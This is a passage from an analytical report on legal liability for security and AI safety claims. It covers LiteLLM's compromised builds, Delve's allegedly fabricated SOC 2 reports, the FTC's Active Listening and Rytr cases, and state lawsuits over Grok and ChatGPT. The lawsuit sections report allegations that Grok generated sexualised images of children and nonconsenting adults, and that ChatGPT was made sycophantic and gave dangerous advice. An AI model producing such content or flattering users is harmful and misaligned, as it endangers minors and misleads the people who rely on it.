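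PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes. TechInformed cites nearly 3.5 million downloads of LiteLLM in one day at the end of March, an average of about 97,000 every 40 minutes. The number of victims was probably far smaller, since many systems request a fixed older version and some download the package repeatedly.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by the two people who run LiteLLM, explains how the attackers most likely got in. The company's automated build process used Trivy, a security scanner made by another firm, and fetched it without specifying a version. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, so the build process ran their code. All the build steps shared one environment, where LiteLLM also kept long-lived passwords for publishing its software. The attackers took those passwords and uploaded their own versions directly to PyPI.

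### What the malware says about the certificate

Any company can suffer an attack, even one whose auditor did excellent work. TechCrunch made this point in its first report, noting that SOC 2 is supposed to cover policies on software dependencies but malware can still get in. A compromised scanner from a respected supplier is hard for any security team to defend against.

The three weaknesses that Dholakia and Jaff describe are better evidence than the attack, because they concern LiteLLM's own practices. An auditor who examined how the company stored its publishing passwords might have objected. But companies choose their own controls to meet the SOC 2 criteria, and the criteria don't specifically require them to fix the version of every tool they use. Without LiteLLM's old report, an outsider can't tell whether the company's controls covered the build process or whether anyone tested them.

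The scope of the report also matters. The attack did not affect LiteLLM's hosted cloud service or its official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway. If management had described only the hosted service, the report could have been accurate but irrelevant to someone who installed the free package. Someone who read "SOC-2 Type 2 certified" on LiteLLM's website could not tell which of these products the accountant had examined.

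LiteLLM's use of Delve also does not establish that anyone fabricated LiteLLM's report. The incident at Context AI adds little evidence, since Delve claimed more than 1,700 customers and two security incidents among that many companies would not be surprising. According to SANS, researchers traced the Context AI breach to an employee who had downloaded cheats for the video game Roblox and infected a computer. Showing that Delve's customers were less secure would require comparing their rate of incidents with that of similar companies.

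LiteLLM told TechCrunch that it was leaving Delve. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced that the company would seek new SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 certification with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and was looking for independent auditors. LiteLLM has since finished at least part of this. *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* states that an independent auditor validated the result, but it does not name the auditor or give the period or subjects covered, so readers have to look for those in the report itself.

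LiteLLM says in the new announcement that this "completes the recertification we announced in March", although the March plan also included ISO/IEC 27001. LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security* now lists only SOC 2 Type II under the question "Has the Vendor been audited / certified?" LiteLLM may have obtained the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate without listing it there, but if it has not, the shorter answer is accurate.

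### A fabricated report and an inflated one

If DeepDelver is right, many Delve reports give results for tests that never took place. A buyer who asked for the full report would still have received dates, a named auditor and pages of test results. The report might even have looked better than a genuine one, which is more likely to contain exceptions. A single report would not have looked suspicious, because the repeated results are obvious only when someone compares reports from several companies.

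Ordinary inflation starts from a valid report, and a buyer can correct it by reading that report. DeepDelver describes a report on Duos Edge, part of a Nasdaq-listed company, which had replaced Delve's standard description with a detailed one of its own. In that description, management stated that the examination covered all five subjects from April to September 2025. By DeepDelver's account, the controls and tests in the same report concerned only security. A reader could have noticed the gap by comparing the two parts, without access to a leak. However, the case isn't entirely one of ordinary inflation, because DeepDelver considers the security tests themselves a rubber stamp.

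The same post describes public "trust pages" that Delve created to list its customers' security measures. DeepDelver alleges that a complete page was ready to publish when a customer first logged in, before any work had been done, and that more than half of the measures on DeepDelver's own page never existed. Delve's defence that templates are only starting points is weaker here, because a customer can publish the page unchanged and readers have no reason to think it is a template.

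IANS advises companies to confirm in writing that the auditor designed its own tests, and to check whether the software platform drafted conclusions for the auditor. It also suggests picking five to ten controls at random and looking for the evidence behind each. A buyer can ask for the same checks, though a small customer of a large vendor may not get an answer. Many large customers don't ask, and DeepDelver reports that quite a few big companies ticked a box without ever opening the author's SOC 2 report.

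### The accountants' response

The AICPA was concerned about fast, cheap reports before the Delve allegations. In "Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility", published in its Journal of Accountancy in February 2026, accountants warned that the push for high volume could reduce quality and objectivity. An article in April covered the ethical risks of working with companies that sell SOC software, including referrals, advertising and conflicts of interest. An audit firm that gets most of its clients from one software company has an incentive not to fail those clients.

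In May the AICPA gave new guidance to peer reviewers, who check audit firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that a firm whose SOC 2 engagements have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests is not following professional standards, and that reviewers should call such engagements "nonconforming". It warns that reading one file is often not enough. Where the risk looks high, reviewers may select several engagements, often about five, and compare the reports. The article does not name Delve, but DeepDelver made the same comparison with the leaked drafts.

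Buyers should not expect too much from these reviews. An audit firm undergoes one every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), so it could sign hundreds of weak reports between reviews. Reviewers must include SOC 2 work in their sample if the firm does any, but a pass gives no assurance about any individual engagement, and the published review may omit some engagements that fell short. A seller could therefore easily inflate the claim that its auditor passed peer review, too.

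The AICPA has also proposed changes to the framework. In October it published new draft criteria for judging controls and invited comments until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). In November it issued a second proposal, on how a company must describe its system (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). Better descriptions would help people who read the reports see which product and suppliers the examination covered, but would not help people who see only the badge.

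The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) now offer a separate certification for AI products. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The AICPA would have little reason to add a standard for agents if an ordinary SOC 2 report already covered how they behave. But "comprehensive" is a broad claim for sellers to repeat, and buyers will still need to ask which agent and version the reviewers examined.

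### ISO/IEC 42001 and "NIST AI RMF compliant"

AI companies' websites also cite ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews by which an organisation manages its AI. An organisation can correctly call itself "certified" under this standard, because an outside body audits it and issues a certificate. The certificate covers the management system, not the organisation's products or models. The garden firm could earn one for a sound procedure for recording and correcting wrong answers, even if its assistant still gave some. The certificate's scope may be a single department or service, and a badge usually omits it.

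"NIST AI RMF compliant" is harder to interpret. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards institute NIST published in 2023, is voluntary guidance on managing the risks of AI. It has no pass mark, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it. A company that calls itself compliant may have tested its product for a year or only filled in a spreadsheet. If the garden firm wrote instead that it had used the framework in May to list the risks of version 3 of its assistant, a garden centre could at least ask to see the list.

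## Claims written by the supplier and repeated by the reseller: the Active Listening case

Delve allegedly gave its customers security pages that they could publish unchanged. MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, two small marketing firms, wrote sales copy for a reseller, CMG Media Corporation, a radio and television broadcaster that does business as Cox Media Group. In May 2026 the FTC announced charges against CMG and both firms. CMG sold small businesses a service called Active Listening, which supposedly used AI to find likely buyers from conversations picked up by phones, televisions and smart speakers. MindSift supplied the service white label, so CMG could sell it as its own.

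According to the FTC, Active Listening used no voice data. The companies bought lists of email addresses from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. The central claim was therefore fabricated from the start, not inflated as it was passed on. The promised consent also concerned privacy, not physical safety. But the case shows who is held responsible when one company writes a false claim and another repeats it, and companies can repeat a developer's safety claims in the same way.

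### The sales copy

The FTC's complaint *In the Matter of MindSift LLC* alleges that MindSift told potential customers, "Yes, your devices are listening to you." MindSift also gave CMG a question to ask small businesses, "Where do you want us to listen?", and ghost-wrote answers for CMG to give those who doubted the service. One answer claimed that voice-related behaviour made up 40% to 50% of the platform's data. The FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation* alleges that CMG coached its employees to repeat that figure. The FTC says the true share was zero. Its *In the Matter of 1010 Digital Works LLC* attributes the same statements to 1010 Digital Works and adds that the company wrote language for both MindSift and CMG.

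CMG's website began with the broadly true point that a voice-activated device has to listen for phrases such as "Hey Siri", and ended by offering a weekly list of people who had talked about needing the customer's product. CMG's employees named Alexa, Google, OpenTable and Samsung among "570 different data sources". CMG also credited the results to AI, while the supplier statements the FTC quotes mention only an "algorithm". The FTC doesn't identify who wrote each line, so the references to AI may have come from CMG or from the suppliers.

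The companies also promised to reach people near the customer, for example within ten miles of Orlando. But the lists covered the whole country, and only a fraction of the people on them lived nearby. CMG could have discovered this by asking where a sample of the people listed lived.

### How accepting app terms became explicit consent

Some small businesses asked whether the service was legal. The suppliers' answer started from the fact that people accept terms of service when they install an app or set up a device, and that those terms may allow microphone access. The FTC doesn't date the statements that followed, so the table orders them by strength.

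| What the suppliers said | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| People "accept" terms that allow microphone access | They clicked through the terms of an app or device |
| People "opted in" to the collection and use of voice data | They chose to let a company use their speech for advertising |
| People "explicitly opted in to share their data" | Someone asked them clearly about sharing, and they agreed |
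| Google will "validate they are opted in" | Google checked that they had agreed |

The suppliers had evidence only for the claim in the first row. According to the FTC, they gave CMG the "explicitly" version to pass on to its customers. The FTC doesn't allege that CMG used that version, but CMG did use the line about Google.

A careful reader could have noticed that the ghost-written answer described the data as "opted-in" but also as "unmatched to a user" when the platform acquired it. If the supplier didn't know whose data it was buying, it could hardly know that the person had agreed. The platform supposedly matched the data to a person afterwards, usually by email address, and the customer could then upload the finished list to Facebook or Google. A match there shows that the address belongs to a Facebook or Google user, but not that the user let another company record conversations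 at home.

The FTC rejected the claim because clicking through mandatory terms is not opt-in consent to such an invasive service, or to the use of voice data from inside people's homes. Consent is opt-in only if people can refuse and still use the app, which mandatory terms don't allow. The FTC added that if Active Listening had worked as advertised, collecting voice data without adequate consent would itself have been illegal.

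The Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted the FTC's settlement to ban the two suppliers from selling surveillance products and require them to obtain affirmative consent. The FTC declined in a letter titled *In the Matter of MindSift LLC* (2026), because no eavesdropping had taken place and the orders only needed to address the false statements.

### Two counts and three payments

The first count, misrepresentation, applies to all three companies. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) sets out the test for deception. The FTC must show that a company's statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something material, meaning something likely to affect their decision. It does not have to show that the company intended to deceive. When the settlement was announced, CMG said that its local marketing team had relied on a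 vendor's materials and had withdrawn them quickly, according to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026). Even if it is true, this explanation is a weak defence, because CMG still made the statements to its customers.

Only MindSift and 1010 Digital Works face the second count, which is that they supplied CMG with the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. Under this doctrine, a business that gives others the material they use to mislead the public is itself liable. Ferguson traces it to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery*, a 1922 Supreme Court case about clothing falsely labelled as wool. The manufacturer argued that it had deceived nobody, because the retailers who bought the clothing knew the labels were false. The Court held it responsible anyway, because the shoppers didn't know. The second count likewise makes the suppliers responsible for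 what CMG told its customers, as well as for their own presentations.

CMG, the reseller, agreed to pay $880,000 of the $930,000 total, or about 95%, and the two suppliers agreed to pay $25,000 each. The FTC doesn't explain the split, but the money is for CMG's customers, and CMG probably collected most of what they spent. Its larger share doesn't mean that the FTC thought it was the most to blame.

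The FTC issued the final orders on 26 August 2026 by a vote of 2–0, and none of the companies admitted or denied the allegations, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026). The orders generally last 20 years and forbid misrepresentations about the features of the companies' marketing services, voice data, consent and geographic targeting. For five years after last using such a claim, each company must keep whatever it relied on to make the claim and any evidence that "contradicts, qualifies, or otherwise calls into question" it, so a reseller can't discard a supplier's caveat during that time.

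### Rytr and the limits of the doctrine

In 2024 the FTC had used the same doctrine against Rytr, which wrote no sales copy for resellers. Rytr sells an AI writing tool that offered 43 kinds of text, including emails, story plots and, from April 2021, reviews. One user typed "this product" and "dog shampoo" and received a review, written as if by a delighted owner, saying the dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat. In its complaint, *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, the FTC alleged that such reviews would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them, and that the feature had "no or de minimis" legitimate use. The FTC banned Rytr from offering a review generator in December 2024, but set the order aside a year later.

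The volume of reviews was the best evidence for the ban. According to the FTC, 24 subscribers each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of nearly one a minute. Because the tool could return three versions at a time, the subscriber may have made only about 13,000 requests, which is still more than any honest customer would need.

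Consumer Reports (2024) supported the order and called the injury to consumers foreseeable. Truth in Advertising, an advertising watchdog, argued that people bought the tool to fabricate reviews, since consumers have no economic reason to pay for help with honest ones (*In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, 2024). However, the review feature was not sold separately. One subscription covered all 43 kinds of text, so a subscriber might have wanted the tool for another kind, such as emails.

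Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, then both commissioners, voted against the case. They objected that the FTC had not identified a single published review drafted by Rytr, so it couldn't show that users posted the drafts uncorrected. Ferguson argued that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, wrote that the case required a misrepresentation by Rytr itself, but users chose the tone and decided whether to post. She added that an invented detail might even help an honest reviewer, who could read the line about shedding, remember that the dog was shedding more, and correct the draft.

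The software industry association SIIA accepted that some tools could create liability. Its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) contrasted Rytr with a hypothetical tool described by Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair. That tool was designed to make deepfakes of tax officials, and its developer knew or should have known that scammers would use it.

Ferguson had become chairman by the time the FTC reversed itself in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports that the agency cited President Trump's AI Action Plan, which calls for a review of FTC orders that burden AI innovation. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* also gives legal reasons. Under it, a supplier may be liable in at least three situations: when it gives sellers deceptive marketing material that they use on consumers, when its product is inherently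 deceptive, or when it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The FTC concluded that none applied to Rytr.

Part of that reasoning is weak. The FTC wrote that its complaint had acknowledged a legitimate use, creating an editable first draft, but the paragraph it cites describes only how the tool quickly produces detailed, genuine-sounding reviews with little effort. Rytr also had some reason to suspect misuse from its records on the handbag subscriber. But suspicion about a few accounts is a better argument for closing those accounts than for banning the feature for everyone.

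Active Listening fits the first of the FTC's situations almost exactly. Advertising Law Updates' *The FTC's "Active Listening" Settlements* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the difference between Rytr and MindSift as "selling the tool vs. writing the lie". MindSift's copy was already false when CMG received it, so CMG could not have used it honestly. Rytr's customer could still delete the claim about a dog's shinier coat. But comparing Rytr to a pencil maker is too generous, because its software invented that claim when the user had typed nothing about the coat. A better distinction is what each supplier knew. Rytr couldn't know what had happened to a stranger's dog, whereas MindSift presumably knew that it was selling email lists.

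### Would a model developer be liable for "safe" copy?

Suppose a model developer gives product makers a sentence for their websites: "Our assistant runs on Model X, so its advice is safe." A firm that sells an assistant to garden centres copies the sentence without testing anything, and the assistant gives wrong dilutions for weedkiller. The firm would be in CMG's position and could not excuse itself by saying that the developer wrote the claim. The developer would probably be liable as well, because it wrote the claim and intended others to repeat it. In the *Shell Oil* matter of 1999, which Ferguson quotes, the FTC asked whether the originator of a false claim had "knowledge or reason to expect that consumers may possibly be deceived". A developer that has never seen the garden assistant has good reason to expect that calling its advice safe may deceive consumers.

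An older case about wet wipes is a closer precedent for model developers, because a developer, unlike MindSift, would usually have real tests. Nice-Pak made wipes that Costco, CVS, Target and other retailers sold under private labels. In 2015 the FTC alleged that Nice-Pak had falsely called the wipes safe for sewers and septic systems, based on tests that didn't reflect real household plumbing. The FTC added a means and instrumentalities count because, it said, Nice-Pak had also given its trade customers material that supposedly substantiated the claims. The final order barred Nice-Pak from making the claims unless it could substantiate them. A developer would be making much the same mistake if it tested single questions and then told product makers that the results proved long conversations safe.

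If the developer publishes a result with its limits in an accurate system card and the garden centre deletes the limits, the garden centre has written the misleading claim. The difficult case is a true sentence that the developer supplies for product pages, such as "Model X refused 98% of dangerous requests". A shopper who reads it on the garden centre's website may well think it describes the assistant. The developer could lower its risk by naming the model version and the test in the same sentence, and by adding that it has not tested the assistant.

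Putting those limits only in the contract might not protect the developer. In *Winsted Hosiery*, the retailers knew the truth about the wool, but that didn't protect the manufacturer. By the same logic, if the copy was misleading, telling only the garden firm about the limits would still leave the developer at legal risk.

A developer could also become liable for failing to stop deceptive marketing that it didn't write. In *Waltham Watch*, a 1963 case that Ferguson describes, a court held a clockmaker liable after it licensed its famous trademark to another company, knew that the company was using it to deceive buyers, and didn't intervene. A developer might face the same argument if it licenses its name to a toymaker, learns that the toymaker presents the name as proof of safety, and does nothing.

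No court has applied the doctrine to a model developer's safety copy, and the Active Listening cases ended in settlements. Holyoak warned in the Rytr case that settlements let the FTC advance theories that a court would probably reject. That warning applies less to supplier-written claims, because in 1963 an appeals court upheld liability against Regina, a supplier that had given retailers deceptive list prices. But Ferguson concedes that the doctrine "becomes less coherent the closer one looks". Courts have sometimes treated it as liability for the supplier's own deception and sometimes as liability for helping with someone else's. A developer that wrote the word "safe" would be at risk under either version, while the risk for one that supplied only the model would depend mostly on what it knew about its customers' advertising. British guidance on green claims divides responsibility along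 a supply chain more explicitly.

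## When developers' own safety statements are challenged: the Grok and ChatGPT lawsuits

MindSift wrote its false copy for a single reseller, but when a model developer makes a false claim about its model's safety, any business that builds on the model may repeat it, assuming that the developer had good evidence. In 2026 at least eleven US states sued developers over allegedly false safety claims. Oregon and Virginia sued the companies behind Grok, and Florida and eight other states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. These companies offer their chatbots directly to the public, and the cases concern what they told their own users, but a toymaker that advertises a bear with ChatGPT inside benefits from the same statements. None of the cases appears to have reached trial, so the allegations remain unproven.

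### Five kinds of statement about Grok

xAI developed Grok, and consumers use it through X, formerly Twitter, as the City of Baltimore (2026) explained in a suit it filed in March. Baltimore objected to xAI's promotion of Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people, according to GigaLaw's *Baltimore Sues xAI, Alleges Grok Chatbot Violates Consumer Protection Law*. SpaceX now owns both xAI and X.

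Oregon and Virginia announced their suits on 23 November. Both allege that the companies told users their safeguards worked while Grok produced sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented. *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) lists the statements that Oregon quotes. The last column of the table suggests what evidence would contradict each one.

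| Where the statement appeared | What it told readers | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| X's platform rules | X has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation | X knowingly tolerated such material |
| xAI's consumer terms | xAI took "measures to limit undesirable training data and outputs" | xAI took no real measures |
| Grok 4 model card | Safeguards are meant to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material | The safeguards were missing, or xAI knew that they often failed |
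| Post by X's safety account, 14 January 2026 | X was limiting edits that put real people in revealing clothing | Users could still easily make such edits |
| Post by Elon Musk, same day | Musk knew of no nude images of minors made by Grok, "Literally zero" | Musk knew of some |

These statements vary widely in how much they claim. The consumer terms would be true even if xAI had taken only a few weak measures. Musk's post is more definite, but it covers only what Musk knew about nude images. It could be literally true and still mislead readers if Grok was producing sexualised images of partly clothed children. Oregon calls the post misleading.

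The model card matters most to other businesses. Few people who open X to edit a photo will have read one, yet Oregon treats the card as a representation to consumers, alongside the rules and the posts. The companies could reply that consumers never relied on the card, or that it described something other than their image generator, Grok Imagine, which is the subject of their public answer. The card covers Grok 4. If Grok Imagine runs on a different model, the court may have to decide whether a safeguard described for Grok 4 was a promise about everything called Grok.

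A company building a product on Grok 4 is much more likely to read the card. If it told its customers that the model refuses such requests and the card was wrong, it would have passed on a false claim in good faith, with no test of its own to rely on.

### What the states say happened

Oregon alleges that xAI's entire safety organisation had only two or three people before Grok Imagine launched in August 2025. It cites the Washington Post, but Robinson notes that the newspaper reported that one AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, and that a few senior leaders handled other safety duties. Oregon applies a description of one team to the whole organisation, much as sellers change what a safety claim is about.

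According to Oregon, xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the national clearing house for missing and exploited children in 2025. More than 90% were of no use at first because xAI had left out the user's identity and location. Robinson points out that Senator Chuck Grassley had released data with the same two figures in April. The figures are good evidence that xAI's reporting was poor, but weaker evidence about Grok's output, since a company may also report what its users upload or request.

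A nonprofit estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute. The estimate shows how heavily people used the feature, but not how many of the images were nonconsensual, because the nonprofit did not assess consent.

### Theories, penalties and the companies' answer

Virginia brings a single count of deception, alleging that the companies misrepresented their safeguards and concealed Grok's tendency to produce such images. The Attorney General of Virginia's *Recent Press Releases* (2026) says that X's "false reassurances" misled millions of Virginians with accounts on the platform.

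Oregon alleges that the companies claimed qualities that Grok and X lacked, failed to disclose defects they knew of, and made several unconscionable design choices, including not building safeguards. The third theory doesn't depend on anything the companies said, so a developer could lose on it even if it had published nothing.

Oregon's penalty is capped at $25,000 per wilful violation and Virginia's at $2,500, so the total depends largely on how a court counts violations. Oregon could collect at most $125,000 if the court counted each of the five statements once, or $12.5 billion if it counted each statement once for every one of 100,000 users. Oregon wants each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable act to count separately and will name a sum at trial. Both states also want an injunction and the money the companies gained, and Virginia asks for restitution to consumers.

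In a statement quoted by Silverman (2026) in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, the companies respond that protecting children is "non-negotiable" and that the people who made this material deliberately broke the terms of service and worked hard to get around the safeguards. They add that they acted promptly to tighten Grok Imagine's protections earlier in the year. When attorneys general wrote to xAI in January, the North Carolina Department of Justice gave the companies some support by acknowledging that new measures appeared to have reduced the number of sexualised images.

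That improvement does less to defend what the companies said before January. Their claim that determined abusers were responsible would also fail for any image that Grok produced in response to a plain request, and a court can establish from records whether that happened. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, also says the companies promoted the missing safeguards as "spicy mode". Openly advertising a spicy mode makes it harder to argue that users expected no sexual content, but no one could tell from it that the tool would undress a real person without permission.

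### Florida's case against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (Route Fifty, 2026) reports that the complaint opens with a picture of OpenAI's parental-controls page, which carries the words "Built with safety in mind". Florida disputes that statement in the first numbered paragraph, which reads "Not so." in full.

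Only some of Florida's ten counts concern what OpenAI said. For those, Florida quotes OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission" and its social media claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Florida also objects that advertisements showing ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, fix cars and manage people's healthcare do not disclose that it can make mistakes. It also argues that ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language falsely represents it as having human characteristics. If a court accepts that argument, the same claim could be made against a product maker that gives the model a name and a friendly personality.

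The fraud count relies mainly on the sentence about teenagers. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT "helps keep" them safe, and Florida replies that ChatGPT "is not safe" for them. Both statements can be true, just as a seat belt can help keep people safe in a dangerous car. But Florida's test, like the FTC's, is whether a statement is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and a parent could easily take "safe by default" to mean that a teenager is safe unless someone changes the settings.

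Some of Florida's evidence concerns a different version of the product from the one OpenAI was describing. Florida says that five of the people in its worst examples used GPT-4o, including Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, after Raine's death, so his death is weak evidence about whether those controls work. It is more relevant to Florida's allegation that OpenAI misrepresented its testing. Florida says OpenAI squeezed months of safety tests into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before Google released a competing model.

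Florida also calls ChatGPT "shockingly unreliable" and cites an international study in which about 45% of answers on world events contained errors. That figure combines several companies' chatbots, so ChatGPT's own rate could be higher or lower. The study also does not measure how well ChatGPT prices tamales, another task in the advertisements.

The Daily Record's *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI over child safety risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies enabling violence. In a statement to NPR, OpenAI said it had built a more protective version for minors, a tool that predicts users' ages, and monitoring tools for parents, and that users whose age is uncertain get the protective version by default. Florida alleges that the free version has no gatekeeping or age verification "whatsoever". Predicting an age is not the same as verifying it, so both could be right about age verification.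 Florida's claim that there is no gatekeeping is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement, and testers could check it by opening a few new accounts.

Florida seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under the state's law, wilful violations include conduct that a company should have known was deceptive, even if it did not know.

### Eight more states

On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states had coordinated the suits, used the same outside lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages. The complaints therefore should not be counted as eight independent investigations.

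The states accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT overly agreeable so that people would trust it, misleading consumers about its safety, and failing to disclose known risks. They are seeking court-ordered changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties, and damages. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some also want to restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. The headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) shows that the complaints go well beyond child safety.

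Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, summarised the deception claim by saying that "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe" while it gives dangerous medical advice. This is Bird's paraphrase, and the statements Florida quotes are more guarded. A court would have to decide whether they amount to the same claim.

OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" and that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, with stronger guardrails and parental controls. OpenAI also said state policies should apply to the whole industry.

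### Praise, aims and facts

Courts generally do not treat puffery as deception, because it is praise so vague or exaggerated that a reasonable buyer wouldn't rely on it. A stated aim misleads if the company doesn't intend to pursue it or does nothing to carry it out. A factual claim can be checked against evidence. Developers often combine all three in one sentence.

| Real wording | Mostly | How to check it |
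|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 is a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" (Altman) | Puffery | Hard to test, though a reader may infer good exam results |
| Safety is "core to our mission" (OpenAI) | Aim | Compare it with staffing, budgets and launch decisions |
| Protections are "designed to refuse any request" for explicit images of minors or real people (Grok's makers) | Aim | Examine the design, then test whether it works |
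| ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on data science tasks (OpenAI) | Fact | Repeat the test |
| OpenAI's protections are ones "that many other AI products lack" | Fact | Compare the products |

An aim is much easier to check when it includes a number. Florida alleges that Altman pledged 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on dangerous future AI, and that the team got 1% to 2%. However, in its 2023 announcement, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over four years. That is a smaller commitment than Florida describes, though 1% to 2% might still fall short of it.

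A stated aim can also turn into a factual claim as companies repeat it. A developer writes that safety is core to its mission. The firm that sells the garden assistant writes that its product runs on "a model built for safety", and the garden centre tells shoppers that the assistant is safe. The developer might escape liability for its wording while the garden centre could not.

### California's rule on catastrophic risk

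California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, deals specifically with developers' safety statements. It bars developers of the largest models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own published safety framework.

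The rule exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim is not exempt. Suppose a developer misconfigures a test of biological risk, publishes the wrong score and corrects it three weeks later. The original statement would probably be exempt if the developer had run the test with ordinary care, but not if its engineers had warned it that the score looked wrong.

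"Catastrophic risk" covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes information that is already public in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

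This rule would apply to almost none of the statements about Grok and ChatGPT quoted above, but it would cover a claim that GPT-6.2 Astra refuses to help people evade DNA-synthesis screening. SecureBio's tests showed how misleading such a claim could be if it left out the configuration.

Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty under SB 53, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to developers above the revenue threshold. If a product maker turns a developer's careful sentence about biological risk into "cannot be misused", it is outside SB 53 unless it trains the models the law covers, and the claim would have to be challenged under ordinary advertising law.

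### The FTC's demands and its accuracy proposal

SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) reported on 30 September that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. A spokesperson confirmed the investigation but declined to say more. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency sent both companies legally binding demands. The investigation does not accuse the companies of wrongdoing, but it could let the FTC compare a developer's internal records with its public assurances, which outsiders cannot do.

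In July the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the statement holds that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, presumably because users expect the most accurate answer the model can give and don't know that the company has adjusted it.

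The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth and that the FTC should concentrate on protecting consumers. Their objection has force because the proposal departs from how the FTC handled Workado, where it compared an advertised percentage with a test result and did not need to decide what a chatbot should say.

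The proposal also needs a baseline for what users expect. That baseline can't be an unsteered answer, because every developer steers its model, for instance by training it to refuse dangerous requests. The states suing OpenAI complain that it steered ChatGPT too little, or towards flattery. A developer could reduce the risk of deception by telling users what it adjusted and why, although that might not satisfy an agency that objects to the adjustment itself.

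### Does liability make developers accurate or quiet?

If a false safety claim can cost a developer millions, its lawyers will presumably ask for evidence before anyone publishes the claim. They can also reduce the risk by deleting it. Florida's complaint gives them a reason to delete admissions as well, because it quotes OpenAI's own statements to prove that the company knew of the dangers. It quotes the 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI warned that the model might give "advice on committing crimes", but leaves out the description that followed of extra training meant to reduce such replies. It also quotes a 2025 post in which OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

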